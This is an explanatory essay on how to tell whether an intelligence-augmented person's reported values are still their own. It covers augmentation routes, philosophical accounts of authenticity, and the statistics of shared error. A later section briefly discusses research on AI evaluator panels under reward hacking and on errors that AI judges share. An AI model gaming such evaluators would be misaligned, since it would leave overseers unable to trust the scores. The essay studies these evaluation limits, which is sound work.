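# How to check whether an augmented person's stated preferences are really their own

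## What an augmented person is and why their stated values would need checking

Human intelligence augmentation means changing a person's brain, genes or thinking tools to raise their ability well above its former level. Some people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) have supported the idea since at least 2010. Some of them hope that researchers much cleverer than anyone alive could solve the alignment problem, which is how to build very capable AI systems that reliably do what humans would want.

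No strongly augmented person exists yet. If some did, they would help decide what powerful machines should aim at, and everyone else would depend on their report of what they value, given in words or in test answers. That report might no longer match their original preference, which is what they valued before the augmentation, including things they had never put into words. Everyone's values change, suddenly or slowly, and this is usually called value drift. Drift isn't always bad, because a person can grow into new values that are authentic, meaning that they belong to the person and the augmentation did not put them there (philosophers disagree about what that takes). But a device or an edited gene might shift someone's values without anyone noticing, including that person.

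### The routes

*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (who writes as tsvibt), compares the main routes to producing people seven standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability. About one person in a trillion is that far above the mean, and only around a hundred billion people have ever lived. Benson-Tilsen repeatedly labels the estimates in the essay's table as made-up numbers, so the rankings are one informed person's judgement.

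Benson-Tilsen's preferred method is germline engineering, which means making a baby from a cell whose genome carries many variants associated with high intelligence. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of such variants. Existing scores explain a little over 12% of the variance in IQ, so the correlation between score and IQ is the square root of that, or slightly more than a third. A genome ten standard deviations above average on the score should therefore give about 10 × 1/3 ≈ 3.3 standard deviations of IQ, roughly 50 points. From an average starting point, that is less than halfway to seven standard deviations. The main obstacle is that nobody fully understands how to give a laboratory-made cell the chemical (epigenetic) state that a healthy embryo needs. The child would also need time to grow up. Checking that person's values would be harder because someone altered as an embryo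 has no original preferences to compare with. Editing the brain cells of adults would allow that comparison, but Benson-Tilsen puts its optimistic ceiling at two or three standard deviations, because many cells would not be edited and many of the relevant genes have already had their effect by adulthood.

Brain-computer interfaces use electrodes to read signals from neurons and send signals back. By Benson-Tilsen's count, implants offered fewer than 10,000 connections, and Benson-Tilsen guesses that a major effect on problem-solving would take more than a million. These figures date from 2025 at the latest, and implants may now offer more. Benson-Tilsen also reports that current electrodes kill more neurons than they record. Programmers do not know what a computer should send back to a brain to make it think better. Benson-Tilsen would rather connect distant brain areas to one another, or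 connect two people.

niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021), collected more hopeful possibilities, such as holding eleven items in mind instead of seven or sending someone a whole mental model at once, but could find no clear account of what "merging" with an AI would involve. The nearest thing was a 2017 article by the writer Tim Urban, who imagined that when the AI supplies an answer, the user will simply feel that they thought of it. That may be pleasant to use. It would also leave the user unable to say which of their thoughts began in the machine.

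Brain emulation would copy a brain into software. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes doing this either by gradually replacing the brain's parts or by scanning the brain, loading the result into a computer and then enhancing it. Both methods are far off, and an Asimov Press essay, *Building Brains on a Computer*, describes human-scale emulation within our lifetime as "a monumental task". According to Benson-Tilsen, scientists partly understand what a neuron does in under a second but understand very little about the processes that take longer than five seconds, which thinking also needs.

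AI assistants are the only route to augmentation already in everyday use. The others remain plans, or devices and techniques that fall well short of strong augmentation. Benson-Tilsen classes external tools such as search engines as "support for thinking" and answers the suggestion that language models might produce geniuses with a flat "no". That answer is now dated, because a researcher with a late-2026 assistant can finish work they could not have finished alone, though whether the *person* has become more able is a separate question.

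### The proposal, and why its defenders would trust such people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI would kill everybody. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's website, sets out what smarter humans could do about it. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is soluble, but that today's researchers resemble alchemists, who could not distinguish feeling that they knew how to make gold from actually knowing. They also do not want to pass the problem to an AI, because an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best humans would be clever enough to be dangerous, and nobody could check its solution. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might learn to catch their own rationalising and confirmation bias, to the point where "whenever they expect to succeed, they do succeed."

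The plan calls for many such researchers, years or decades for them to work, and a halt to frontier AI development in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is very uncertain whether the plan would work, and they want people to explore other options too.

The book's website says these researchers could be believed about their values because humans come "pre-aligned". It says the cleverest people have the same basic prosocial motives as everyone else, and modestly augmented people would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions. Nobody's integrity would have to survive their mind growing millions of times larger. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that ordinary human trouble could still arise, including a power grab, but they expect it to be manageable if the people are visibly altruistic from the start, the enhancement goes slowly, and the institution around them has good incentives.

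This case is reasonable, and it would be strange to treat a slightly cleverer human as an alien. But most of it concerns what people are like before they are augmented. Selecting altruists ensures only that they were altruistic when selected. Augmenting them slowly helps only if someone can detect drift in their values while it is still small, which requires a working check. It is also hard to call an augmentation "modest" if it gives someone a level of ability found in one person in a trillion.

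Defenders of augmentation also expect some change in values. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen responds to the complaint that the world needs wisdom more than IQ by arguing that wisdom and judgement are difficult cognitive tasks too, and that even values depend on understanding. If so, a person who reports exactly the same values after augmentation may have failed to benefit from it, and a change in reported values is not by itself a reason for alarm.

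Sources disagree about whether emulation would preserve human values. *Digital people could make AI safer* makes the optimistic claim that it would, and that others could trust emulated people's judgement as much as any human's. Benson-Tilsen thinks emulation has much more potential for value drift than any other route, because much of what people care about depends on structures beneath the cortex, which vary more in their physiology than the cortex does and would take substantially more work to model accurately. Engineers who copied what they could and filled the gaps by trial and error might produce an emulation that reasons well but cares about the wrong things. The other routes start from a working human brain and modify it. Ranking emulation as the route most prone to value drift therefore seems right, but the ranking doesn't establish how safe an implant would be.

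Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) includes "augmentation" in a list of ways to choose an AI's motives. It means starting with a creature whose motives are already good and making it smarter. As the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 14* summarise the other options, a designer could write the goals down, narrow the range of things the AI wants to interfere with, or give it a procedure for working out what people value. Brain emulations, which could be augmented, would probably have human desires, "at least at the start". One commenter in the group objected that brain injuries can change a person's character dramatically, and that new abilities might likewise upset whatever keeps a mind in order. Improving a brain may not affect character as injuring it does, but the example shows that physical changes to the brain can alter character.

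*Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, an essay on implants, takes the opposite view, that values should become more stable as intelligence and introspection increase together, because people can inspect and steer their own minds. No experiment supports this yet. The essay concedes that most people are bad at keeping their values steady when newly powerful, and it offers no algorithm that would improve thinking while leaving introspection intact. Benson-Tilsen, who shares the essay's view, acknowledges that very smart people can talk themselves into false beliefs, but expects this to get harder as the facts become more concrete to them.

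### An argument from 2010

People interested in AI risk debated much of this online in March 2010, in a long exchange about whether to pursue brain emulation before AI designed from scratch. The opening argument for emulation was that the world already contains many reasonably sane minds, so we could speed those up. It compared a society that gives internet access to an AI its makers believe to be benevolent with one that uploads a thousand of its best engineers, physicists, psychologists, philosophers and business people. If a few of the thousand turned out to be sociopaths, the argument went, the rest could stop them.

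A critic replied that nobody understands human preferences well enough to hold them constant. It is very hard to raise an emulated person's intelligence without changing what they want. So either the enhancement is almost nothing, or the person's values drift until they become wise enough to stop and protect them, and the values they then protect are different from the ones they started with.

A defender of emulation disagreed that value drift is a loss, arguing that people really want the values they would reach after becoming smarter and thinking for longer, rather than their present ones. Some AI theorists had proposed that a machine should calculate those values, an approach called extrapolated volition. The defender preferred to make people smarter and see what they then valued, while maintaining a large and diverse culture that could correct individuals who went badly wrong. Another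 participant replied that this would still involve guesswork, because the enhancement itself might introduce subtle psychological changes, and people's later values would then be partly a result of the procedure.

The critic and the defender disagreed partly because they used the word "preference" differently, so the defender suggested two labels. *Exact* preference, the critic's notion, is the complete goal that it would be best, by your own standards and after full reflection, to give to an immensely powerful AI. It is fixed by definition, though it can call for change. The critic compared it to a program whose source code stays fixed but which can produce surprises when it runs. *Complex* preference is the messy, shifting set of wants that people actually express. The defender doubted that these wants had a fixed core, since each preference might rest on others in a loop, and examining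 one's preferences might change them.

What people say they want now probably doesn't match their exact preferences. Emulation might therefore produce people whose exact preferences have changed, which would be bad, people who express the same exact preferences more accurately, which would be good, or something in between. From the outside, all of these look like a person whose stated values have changed.

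They still disagreed about where drift leads. The critic argued that it does not correct itself. A successor with slightly different values has no reason to steer back, and each shift is unrelated to the last, so the values move further and further from the original ones even if no single step looks alarming. The defender pointed out that human preferences have changed over centuries, and each person's change over years, and hardly anybody minds. The critic replied that people will always approve of the values they have now, but their past selves would have preferred to keep the old ones.

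That last reply is a good one, and it applies to implants as much as to emulations. An augmented person's contentment with their new values is consistent with both growth and damage. The claim that drift is ruinous also assumes that losing even a small part of what people value is very harmful. The critic took this for granted, while the defender would have accepted a little drift to avoid a catastrophe. Their remaining disagreement was about a probability, and nobody had any data on it.

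### The engineer

In an invented case, an engineer joins an alignment project. Before her operation, she says that people should keep control of large decisions, even if that somewhat reduces welfare. For example, she says a city should be free to vote down the plan that would make its residents healthiest. She then receives an implant that makes her far better at her work. A year later, she says that welfare comes first and that control matters only to the extent that it improves people's lives. Nine colleagues with the same implant agree with her.

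There are reasons to expect a change in this direction. A reader commenting on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* warned that a rapidly improving mind that stays kind, but has made no specific commitment to the people who already exist, could easily slide into some form of utilitarianism. Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare. The engineer's change is a mild version of this. It has five explanations, which can occur together.

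- Better reasoning. She cared all along about how people's lives go, and valued control because she thought it protected them. Now she can follow the consequences further and sees that it often does not. Her report has changed and her original preference has survived.
- Changed values. The implant dulled the discomfort she used to feel when someone overruled another person. She reasons superbly from a different starting point, and to her it probably feels like insight.
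- Poor self-knowledge. If a real vote came up she would still defend the city's right to choose. She is sincerely wrong about herself, perhaps because she has mistaken a fluent argument for a conviction.
- Insincerity. She knows what she values and says something else, to please the people who run the project, to keep the implant, or to get into a position where she can act on aims that she keeps quiet about.
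- A device that garbles the message. Suppose the implant also turns her brain signals into text. What appears on the screen is then partly the software's guess, and the sentence about welfare may not be hers.

The right response differs in each case. If she has reasoned better, the project should probably listen to her, since this is what it paid for. If the implant changed her values, following her advice would lead the project away from what it set out to protect, and the quality of her arguments would make matters worse. If the problem is garbling, the project needs a different kind of engineer. The agreement of the nine colleagues does little to show which case applies, because ten people would agree whether they had all seen the same truth or the same hardware had pushed them all the same way.

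### What it means to have no ground truth

Ground truth is an independently known right answer that a report can be checked against. If the engineer says the implant has improved her arithmetic, an examiner can test her with some sums, but nobody has ground truth for her values.

Her statement from before the operation is an imperfect check because it was also a report, and she could have been insincere or mistaken about herself when she made it. She accepted "some cost in welfare" without saying how much, and may never have pictured a case in which a thousand people would die. Her new report could therefore contradict what she said then and still fit what she preferred then. If emulation ever allowed a saved copy of her earlier self, the copy could answer the questions she never considered, but its answers would also be reports.

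There may still be a fact about what a person prefers. The critic in the 2010 exchange believed that people have an exact preference which nobody yet knows how to extract, while the defender suspected that no such thing exists. The difference matters little to someone who has to decide this month whether to act on the engineer's advice, because neither position provides an answer to check against. Yudkowsky and Soares give the lack of ground truth as one reason not to let an AI do alignment research. It is also a reason against relying on augmented people, though a weaker one if their brains do stay close to ours.

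Researchers cannot directly measure how often a check on the engineer's values is wrong, because they have no more reliable method to compare it with. Doctors can measure how often a quick blood test misses a disease by trying it on patients they have already diagnosed with a slower, more reliable method. Researchers can try out a check on ordinary volunteers, in experiments where they recorded the preference beforehand or planted it themselves, and count how often the check is wrong. But to apply that error rate to the engineer, they have to assume that it still holds for a brain unlike any in the experiment.

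## Philosophical accounts of an authentic preference

Even with a complete and accurate record of the engineer's mind from the week before her operation to the present day, an examiner would still have to decide which of the preferences in it are hers. Philosophers have worked on that question for more than fifty years, usually under the name of autonomy (self-government) and with addicts, brainwashing victims or psychiatric patients in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), their definitions tend to require both competence, such as being able to reason and control oneself, and authenticity. The engineer's competence has increased, so the doubt is about her authenticity, and philosophers disagree about what authenticity requires.

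### Five accounts

The best-known account comes from a 1971 essay by Harry Frankfurt, which appears in Watson's collection *Free Will* (1982). Frankfurt imagines addicts with equally irresistible cravings. One hates his craving. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt calls this desire about his desires a second-order volition, and because of it the addict can say that he takes the drug against his will. Another is delighted with his craving and would restore it if it faded. He has made it his own, though he couldn't resist it if he tried. On this account a desire is authentic if the person endorses it on reflection, and the evidence is what she says when she thinks it over. Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, held a similar view but added that the endorsement must meet certain procedural constraints.

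Two people can endorse the same desire but have acquired it in very different ways. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele describes Ann, a philosopher who works twelve hours a day because she loves it, and her colleague Beth, who has other interests until brainwashers hired by the dean secretly give her Ann's values. Beth is now as happy with her working life as Ann is. If Ann's devotion is authentic and Beth's isn't, the difference must lie in the past. John Christman had already proposed historical conditions for authenticity, which Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993). On his account, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. The evidence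 would be device logs, dated notes and anything else that shows how the desire arose.

In *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017) look instead at how a preference fits with the person's other values. They identify the true self with the values and rational beliefs that cohere with one another, which tend to last because the person has good reasons for them. A big change can still be authentic if something the person already valued explains it. Ebenezer Scrooge becomes generous almost overnight, but the ghosts persuade him by appealing to his existing wish not to die alone and despised. An examiner using this account would ask for the person's reasons and trace them to older commitments.

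Another approach treats the self as a life story. In *Losing Meaning*, Leuenberger (2021) describes narrative identity as a largely implicit, evolving story that connects a person's experiences, traits, goals and values. A preference would then be authentic if it makes sense within that story. But Leuenberger adds that people can explain their behaviour either by their reasons or by their biochemistry. Someone who realises that he is angry because he is hungry stops looking for what the anger was about. His story still makes sense, but the anger no longer means anything in it. The engineer could likewise explain her new view by saying "I read the mortality figures" or "the implant damped a circuit", and only the first explanation makes the view an expression of who she is.

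Peter Railton's account concerns what is good for a person, but it is easily adapted to the question of whether a preference is authentic. In *Moral Realism* (1986), a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. A Lonnie who knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without mistakes would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) places Railton's account in a family of theories about the values people would have if they knew more, had more of the desires they want to have, and had acquired them by processes they approve of. The extrapolated volition discussed in the 2010 debate about emulation belongs to the same family. Since nobody can interview a perfectly informed version of a person, the nearest available evidence is what happens to an ordinary person's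 preferences when they get more facts, more time and some competent critics.

### Applying the accounts to the engineer

Suppose investigators somehow learned that an implant had dulled a woman's discomfort at seeing people overruled and had not otherwise changed her values. When she later met the usual arguments for putting welfare first, she no longer felt any resistance to them.

| Account | What the examiner looks at | Is the new view hers? |
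|---|---|---|
| Reflective endorsement | Whether she stands by it on reflection | Yes |
| History free of manipulation | How it arose, and whether she would have resisted had she watched it happen | Probably not |
| Fit with other values | Which of her older values support it | Yes, if her old concern for people's lives really explains the change |
| Narrative continuity | Whether her reasons and experiences make sense of it | Yes, until she learns about the dulling |
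| Better-informed self | What she would have wanted before the operation, with full information | Unknown, and possibly yes |

The last row may look odd because the account is only about which view she ends up with. The implant could, by luck, have pushed her to the same view her earlier self would have reached by learning more. Someone who cares how she reached that view will not accept this result, but someone who only wants good advice about cities might.

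How to judge the fit among the engineer's values depends on what her discomfort was. Pugh and colleagues distinguish changed traits from changed values. They describe a 70-year-old man with Parkinson's disease whose brain stimulation gave him sexual urges he did not want. His values seem not to have changed, so he could weigh the urges against the relief from his symptoms. Stimulation can also make patients apathetic, and an apathetic patient may want to continue the treatment because she no longer cares what it does to her. Pugh and colleagues would give her preference much less weight, especially if she says something different with the device off. If the engineer's discomfort was only a reflex, she may be right to be glad that it has gone. But if it was how she noticed that something she valued was at stake, the implant has damaged that value, and her remaining values will fit together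 better because it no longer conflicts with them.

Most of these accounts come from debates about whether to let people run their own lives, which affects how demanding they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that any plausible definition of basic autonomy has to count most adults as autonomous. *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics* (Pugh, 2020) explains that a theory can be so strict that it denies authority to people who deserve it, or so lax that it grants authority to harmful decisions. Too strict a theory can harm a patient who refuses surgery. But a project can decline to follow the engineer's advice about AI without interfering in her life, and wrongly trusting her would harm everyone else. So a stricter standard seems right for her than for a patient, probably one that requires her preferences to have been formed in a legitimate way as well as endorsed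 by her.

### If the implant altered the judge

Reflective endorsement faced objections before anyone applied it to implants. Watson argued in 1975 that a second-order volition is just another desire. If a craving needs a further desire to endorse it, that desire needs one too, and so on without end. Frankfurt had anticipated this and answered that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels, leaving no further question to ask. Watson thought this was arbitrary, because the person has merely announced that she will stop asking. Frankfurt later appealed to satisfaction instead, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* explains as an absence of restlessness or resistance. For the engineer, this is a worse test than the one it replaced, because an implant that dulls discomfort produces that same absence.

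Watson instead identified the person with her values, meaning the principles and ends that she would describe, in a cool and honest moment, as making up a good and defensible life. She can question any one of them in light of the others, but she can't step back from all of them at once. That seems true, but it means that if the implant altered all her values together, she would have no unaltered value from which to notice the change. Watson admits in a footnote that indoctrination is as much a problem for this account as for Frankfurt's.

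An augmented person's endorsement of a view is evidence that the view is her own only to the extent that she would be more likely to endorse it if it were. If she would endorse her own view 95% of the time, but might endorse one planted by the implant only 20% of the time because she can still object to it, her endorsement should multiply the examiner's odds that the view is hers by almost five (0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75). If the implant also altered the judgment she uses to endorse views, the second figure rises towards 95%, the ratio falls towards one, and the examiner learns almost nothing. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for any device.

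Rejection is more informative. If she says that the new view feels foreign to her, the implant has at least not made her accept it fully. Some patients with brain implants do report similar feelings. But such a feeling doesn't settle whether the view is her own. Killmister argues in *The Woody Allen Puzzle* that people can be alienated from things that are authentically theirs. Christman's own account depends on self-reflection, but he concedes in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* that it appears to need more self-knowledge than most people can achieve.

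Dworkin's procedural constraints were meant to exclude endorsements that come from manipulation, by ruling out influences that make the process of identifying with a desire alien to the person. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, argues that someone can satisfy both of Dworkin's conditions and still not be autonomous. The rule may also be circular, because "alien" just means "not authentically hers", which is what the definition was supposed to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that a manipulator could make each of a person's endorsements highly responsive to reasons, and that it is very hard to separate reasoning that confers autonomy from reasoning that undermines it without begging the question.

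Pugh and colleagues have a better reply. They accept that a person's evaluation can't prove its own authenticity, and propose checking whether it fits a coherent character that has changed in intelligible ways. The implant can't alter some of the evidence of that history, such as letters, old arguments and decisions the augmented person made before the operation. But the examiner has to work from those records, not from the person's memory of them. A much cleverer person is also better at finding a reasonable-sounding explanation for a change from any old value to any new one, so such an explanation is weaker evidence in her case than in Scrooge's.

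### Small steps and earlier standards

One remedy is to augment the person gradually and ask for her endorsement at each stage, while the part of her that judges is still nearly intact. Pugh and colleagues give this idea some support by comparing authentic change to rebuilding a raft at sea. In their view, a person can replace many or even all of her values over time, provided that at each replacement she keeps some other value that makes sense of the change.

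An augmented person may approve every upgrade in a sequence even though her original self would have rejected the final result. Suppose she would accept any version of herself within three points of her current position on a hundred-point scale of how readily she would trade people's control for their welfare. Twenty upgrades that each move her one point in the same direction will all pass, but the final version will be twenty points from the first, who would have rejected it. Gradual augmentation is still worth doing because it catches sudden changes, though it may make slow drift harder to notice. Leuenberger observes that people adjust their self-narratives more easily when change is gradual. This is good for a patient's peace of mind, but it makes her unease a less reliable sign that her preferences have changed.

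Comparing every version of the engineer with the first one would stop this sequence at the fourth upgrade. Judging her by her earlier standards is the most direct way to avoid the circularity, since the implant can't have altered what she wrote down before she had it. The drawback is that if she was wrong about something then, this test will rule out the improvement along with the damage, and the project was meant to improve her.

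She could reduce that drawback by recording which kinds of change she would accept, as well as her current views. She might write that she would give up her view about control if the argument started from something she already cares about and would convince her even while she still felt the old discomfort. Pugh and colleagues give consent a similar role: a patient who agrees to brain stimulation in order to lose her desire to be thin can make sense of losing it, even though she doesn't understand the mechanism. But consent covers only what the person had in mind, and the engineer agreed to think better without being asked about feeling less.

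L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) suggests a limit to how much anyone can settle in advance. Some experiences change what a person cares about and also teach her what something is like, which she could not have learned any other way. Paul's example is an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say that it's wonderful and that no human could understand, but they are judging with the preferences they acquired as vampires. The person deciding can't imagine what being a vampire would be like, so she can't assign it a value, and she can't tell whether to defer to her present preferences or to the ones she would acquire. The engineer's nine contented colleagues are like those friends, because they too are judging the change after it has happened to them.

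Paul's argument against relying on earlier standards is strongest where the value of an outcome depends on what it is like to live through it, as it does with being augmented. It is weaker for public questions. Before her augmentation, the engineer could already have considered whether a city may vote down a health plan, and said a good deal about it. Paul suggests that people facing choices that will change them can ask whether they want to discover who they will become. That might be a sensible way to decide about having a child, but it would be useless as a basis for trusting the engineer, because someone who consents on those terms has agreed to whatever values she ends up with.

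### The better-informed self

In Railton's account, the adviser is the original person with information added and errors removed. The augmented engineer may not fit that description, even though she knows more than she did and reasons better, because the implant may also have removed one of her concerns. If so, the project can't settle the question just by listening to her. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend this family of theories partly because it leaves room for moral progress. They also list as an open question how resilient human values are to imperfect extrapolation, which matters here because an implant with side effects is an imperfect extrapolation.

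Other critics doubt that the idea of a perfect adviser makes sense. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argues that full information about possible lives must include what they are like from the inside, and that no single mind can collect it. A life lived in ignorance of the alternatives feels the way it does because of that ignorance, so someone who already knows the alternatives can't experience it. The adviser might live each life, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end, but we have no particular reason to expect someone in that state to weigh the lives well. Sobel adds that the adviser might see our ordinary lives as we see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that we would be better off dead.

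Connie Rosati argues in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that people take in information through a personality, and that becoming fully informed would alter that personality. The fully informed version of someone could therefore be a person whose outlook she doesn't recognise and whose advice has no special claim on her. A full information account can require that this adviser keep her essential traits, but it then has to explain which traits are essential, which again raises the question of what is authentic to her.

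These objections target an idealisation, and a little information plainly helps, as it does when it leads Lonnie to drink the water. If the engineer changed her mind because of a fact about how cities work, an examiner can tell that fact to unaugmented people who share her old view and see whether they change their minds too. The objections have more force as the augmentation gets stronger, because the gap between the person and her adviser widens. The proposal's goal is people far more intelligent than von Neumann, who would have a weak case for claiming that they are only their old selves with better information.

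### Questions that had no original answer

On some questions, the engineer may never have had an original preference to find or lose. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with similar average payoffs. In a typical pair from this research, one bet has a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1, while the other has an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Each is worth about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the safer bet when asked which they would rather play, but put a higher price on the riskier one. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 students priced the riskier bet higher every time they had chosen the safer one. The effect persisted with real money and in a Las Vegas casino.

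The usual explanation is that people asked for a price start from the dollar amounts, while people asked to choose pay more attention to the odds. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people often build a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever the question makes prominent. In 1990 Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler illustrated the possibilities with an old joke about three baseball umpires: one says he calls the pitches as he sees them, another says he calls them as they are, and the third says they aren't anything until he calls them.

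The reversals don't prove the third umpire right. There may be a real preference underneath that at least one of the two questions distorts. Muehlhauser and Helm speculate that people's choices look inconsistent because several valuation systems in the brain compete, and that the deliberate, goal-directed one might contain something like a hidden set of consistent values. That was a conjecture in 2012, and even if it holds for some choices, it may not hold for all of them. The constructed view also doesn't mean that people have no settled preferences. Nobody reverses between winning $10 and winning $5, and the engineer was firm that a city may reject a plan that would make its residents somewhat healthier. But her answer about how many deaths would have changed her mind might have depended on whether the question was about lives lost or percentages.

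A check can therefore establish different things depending on whether she had a settled answer to the question. If she had one that is now hard to get at, a check can be right or wrong about it. When two checks disagree, at least one is mistaken, and more evidence should help. If she had no answer, a check has no fact to uncover, and more questioning might produce a steady reply simply because she remembers what she said last time. An examiner can still establish the range of answers she would have given under different reasonable wordings. A later report inside that range is not evidence of drift, although the implant may have determined where in the range it fell. A report well outside the range is a change that needs explaining.

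An examiner will often not know whether the engineer already had a stable preference on a question, and it is too late to find out once she has the implant. Finding out before the operation is fairly easy. Someone can put the same dilemmas to her in several wordings, some weeks apart, and note which answers stay the same and which change with the wording. If her answers on the city's vote stayed the same before the operation and she now says the opposite, there is an original preference to compare her new answer with. On the thousand deaths she may have no original preference, and then the project has to decide who gets to settle the question, because checking the engineer cannot determine that.

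## What mathematics allows when no true answer is available

Suppose the engineer did have a settled preference before her operation, and that it has a place on the hundred-point scale of how readily she would trade people's control for their welfare. The simplest model of her report a year later has three parts:

report = original preference + shared shift + individual noise

The shared shift is the implant's effect on the answers of everyone who has it. The noise is anything specific to one person on one day, such as a misread question, and it averages to zero over many people.

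Suppose the engineer and her nine colleagues all had the same original preference, and their reports now average 70. They may have started at 70 and been unaffected by the implant, or started at 50 and been shifted 20 points by it. The reports would look the same in either case, and asking more people wouldn't help. If noise typically moves an answer by 10 points, the average of ten reports will miss by about 3 points and the average of a thousand by about 0.3. But these averages approach the sum of the original preference and the shift, so even a million reports wouldn't show how much of the 70 came from each. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would reveal it under stated assumptions, and in this model the original preference isn't identifiable.

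Some of the 20-point shift could also come from better reasoning, so an examiner who somehow learned the size of the shift would still have to find out how much of it was damage.

### What disagreement measures

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a more general version of this for panels of AI models that score another model's answers. In their model, a judge's score is the answer's true quality, plus an offset, plus an error that varies from answer to answer. If you add any amount to an answer's true quality and subtract the same amount from every judge's error, the scores don't change, so no calculation that uses only the scores can detect the switch. The amount can differ from one answer to the next, so the problem isn't limited to a constant shift of 20 points.

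The judges' disagreement does reveal something, but only about the errors they don't share. Suppose the implant's effect varies from question to question, typically moving all ten reports together by 20 points, while individual noise moves each one by 5. The reports will then sit within about 5 points of their average, which looks reassuring, and the average will typically be wrong by 20. If instead there is no shared error and the individual noise is 20 points, the reports will scatter widely, but their average will be wrong by only about 6. The group that looks worse is three times as accurate. (The effective number of reports, meaning how many independent reports would carry as much information, is barely more than one in the first group and ten in the second.)

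A constant shift does less harm than a varying one if the project only needs the engineer's ranking of some options. Adding 20 points to every option leaves her ranking unchanged, but adding 20 points only to the options that favour welfare can change which comes first. *Wrong Together* (2026) gives some idea of the proportions of constant and varying error, though in a different setting, where AI systems simulated survey respondents in various countries. The simulators shared 58% of their error variance. About two-thirds of the shared part was the same in every country, so it cancelled when the researchers compared one country with another, but the average error fell only from 0.199 to 0.166. The researchers could measure the shared part only because they had true values to compare the simulations with.

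Afrin and Shihab conclude that a panel of judges needs either an outside standard, which they call an anchor, or extra assumptions. An imperfect anchor's errors look the same as errors shared by all the judges. If the engineer's old statement put her 15 points too low, all ten colleagues would seem to have moved 15 points further than they did. Two anchors with unrelated errors solve this, since an error that shows up against both probably comes from the judges. In simulated data, this correction recovered a shared-plus-individual error of 0.625 to within 0.002.

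The results with real AI judges were much weaker. Two candidate anchors correlated at 0.42 on school maths problems and at −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Questions about values are surely more like the open-ended prompts. A guarantee that Afrin and Shihab calculated from 80 pairs of maths answers was too loose to be informative, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs. For the engineer, the two anchors might be her written statement and an old friend's account of her. But if she misdescribed herself in writing, she probably did so to the friend too.

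### Estimating error rates without the right answers

Medicine has a method that seems to measure a test's error rate without knowing who is really infected. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, took results from two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, without assuming that either was accurate. Doctors had given both tests to 555 people in a school district, where tuberculosis was rare, and 1,322 people in a study at a sanatorium, where it was common. Using only the counts of who tested positive on which test, Hui and Walter estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second were infected, that the Mantoux missed 3.4% of infections, and that the Tine missed 3.1%. They could compare the last two figures with results from 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture, among whom the Mantoux had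 missed 3.0% and the Tine 3.3%.

The method relies on the assumption that, among people who have the disease and among those who don't, a mistake by one test doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. If so, the tests agree more often than chance only because both respond to the disease, and their pattern of agreement helps you estimate how well each one detects it.

Solving for all the unknowns also requires enough data. Three yes/no tests can produce eight patterns of results. The proportions of people showing each pattern must add up to one, so the data supply seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the share of people who have the disease, and a false-positive rate and a false-negative rate for each test.

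| Design | Numbers in the data | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Two tests, two populations, same error rates in both | 6 | 6 |
| Two tests, two populations, different error rates in each | 6 | 10 |
| Three tests, one population, errors linked in pairs | 7 | 13 |

The third row is Hui and Walter's study, whose design also requires the disease to be more common in one population than in the other. An examiner might apply this design to the engineer by treating people with the implant as one population and people without it as the other, but would have to assume that a check on someone's values makes mistakes equally often in both. If the implant changes the error rates, the fourth row applies and there are too many unknowns.

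*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes a related method for patient records in which several observers may have made mistakes. Crowdsourcing companies now use it to grade the workers who label their data. The method starts with a guess at the right answers, usually the majority's, and scores each worker against it. It then revises the guess, giving more weight to the workers who scored well, and repeats these steps until the answers stop changing. Suppose someone ran it on moral questions put to ten people with the same implant and three people without one. The first guess would mostly match the implanted people's answers, so the other three would score badly and count for less in the next round. The method would end up rating the ten as highly reliable.

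Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, make the same point about methods that estimate accuracy from agreement, which count shared errors as correct answers. (Their own method looks for contradictions instead, and can establish that there is at least a certain amount of shared error, though not how much there is in total.)

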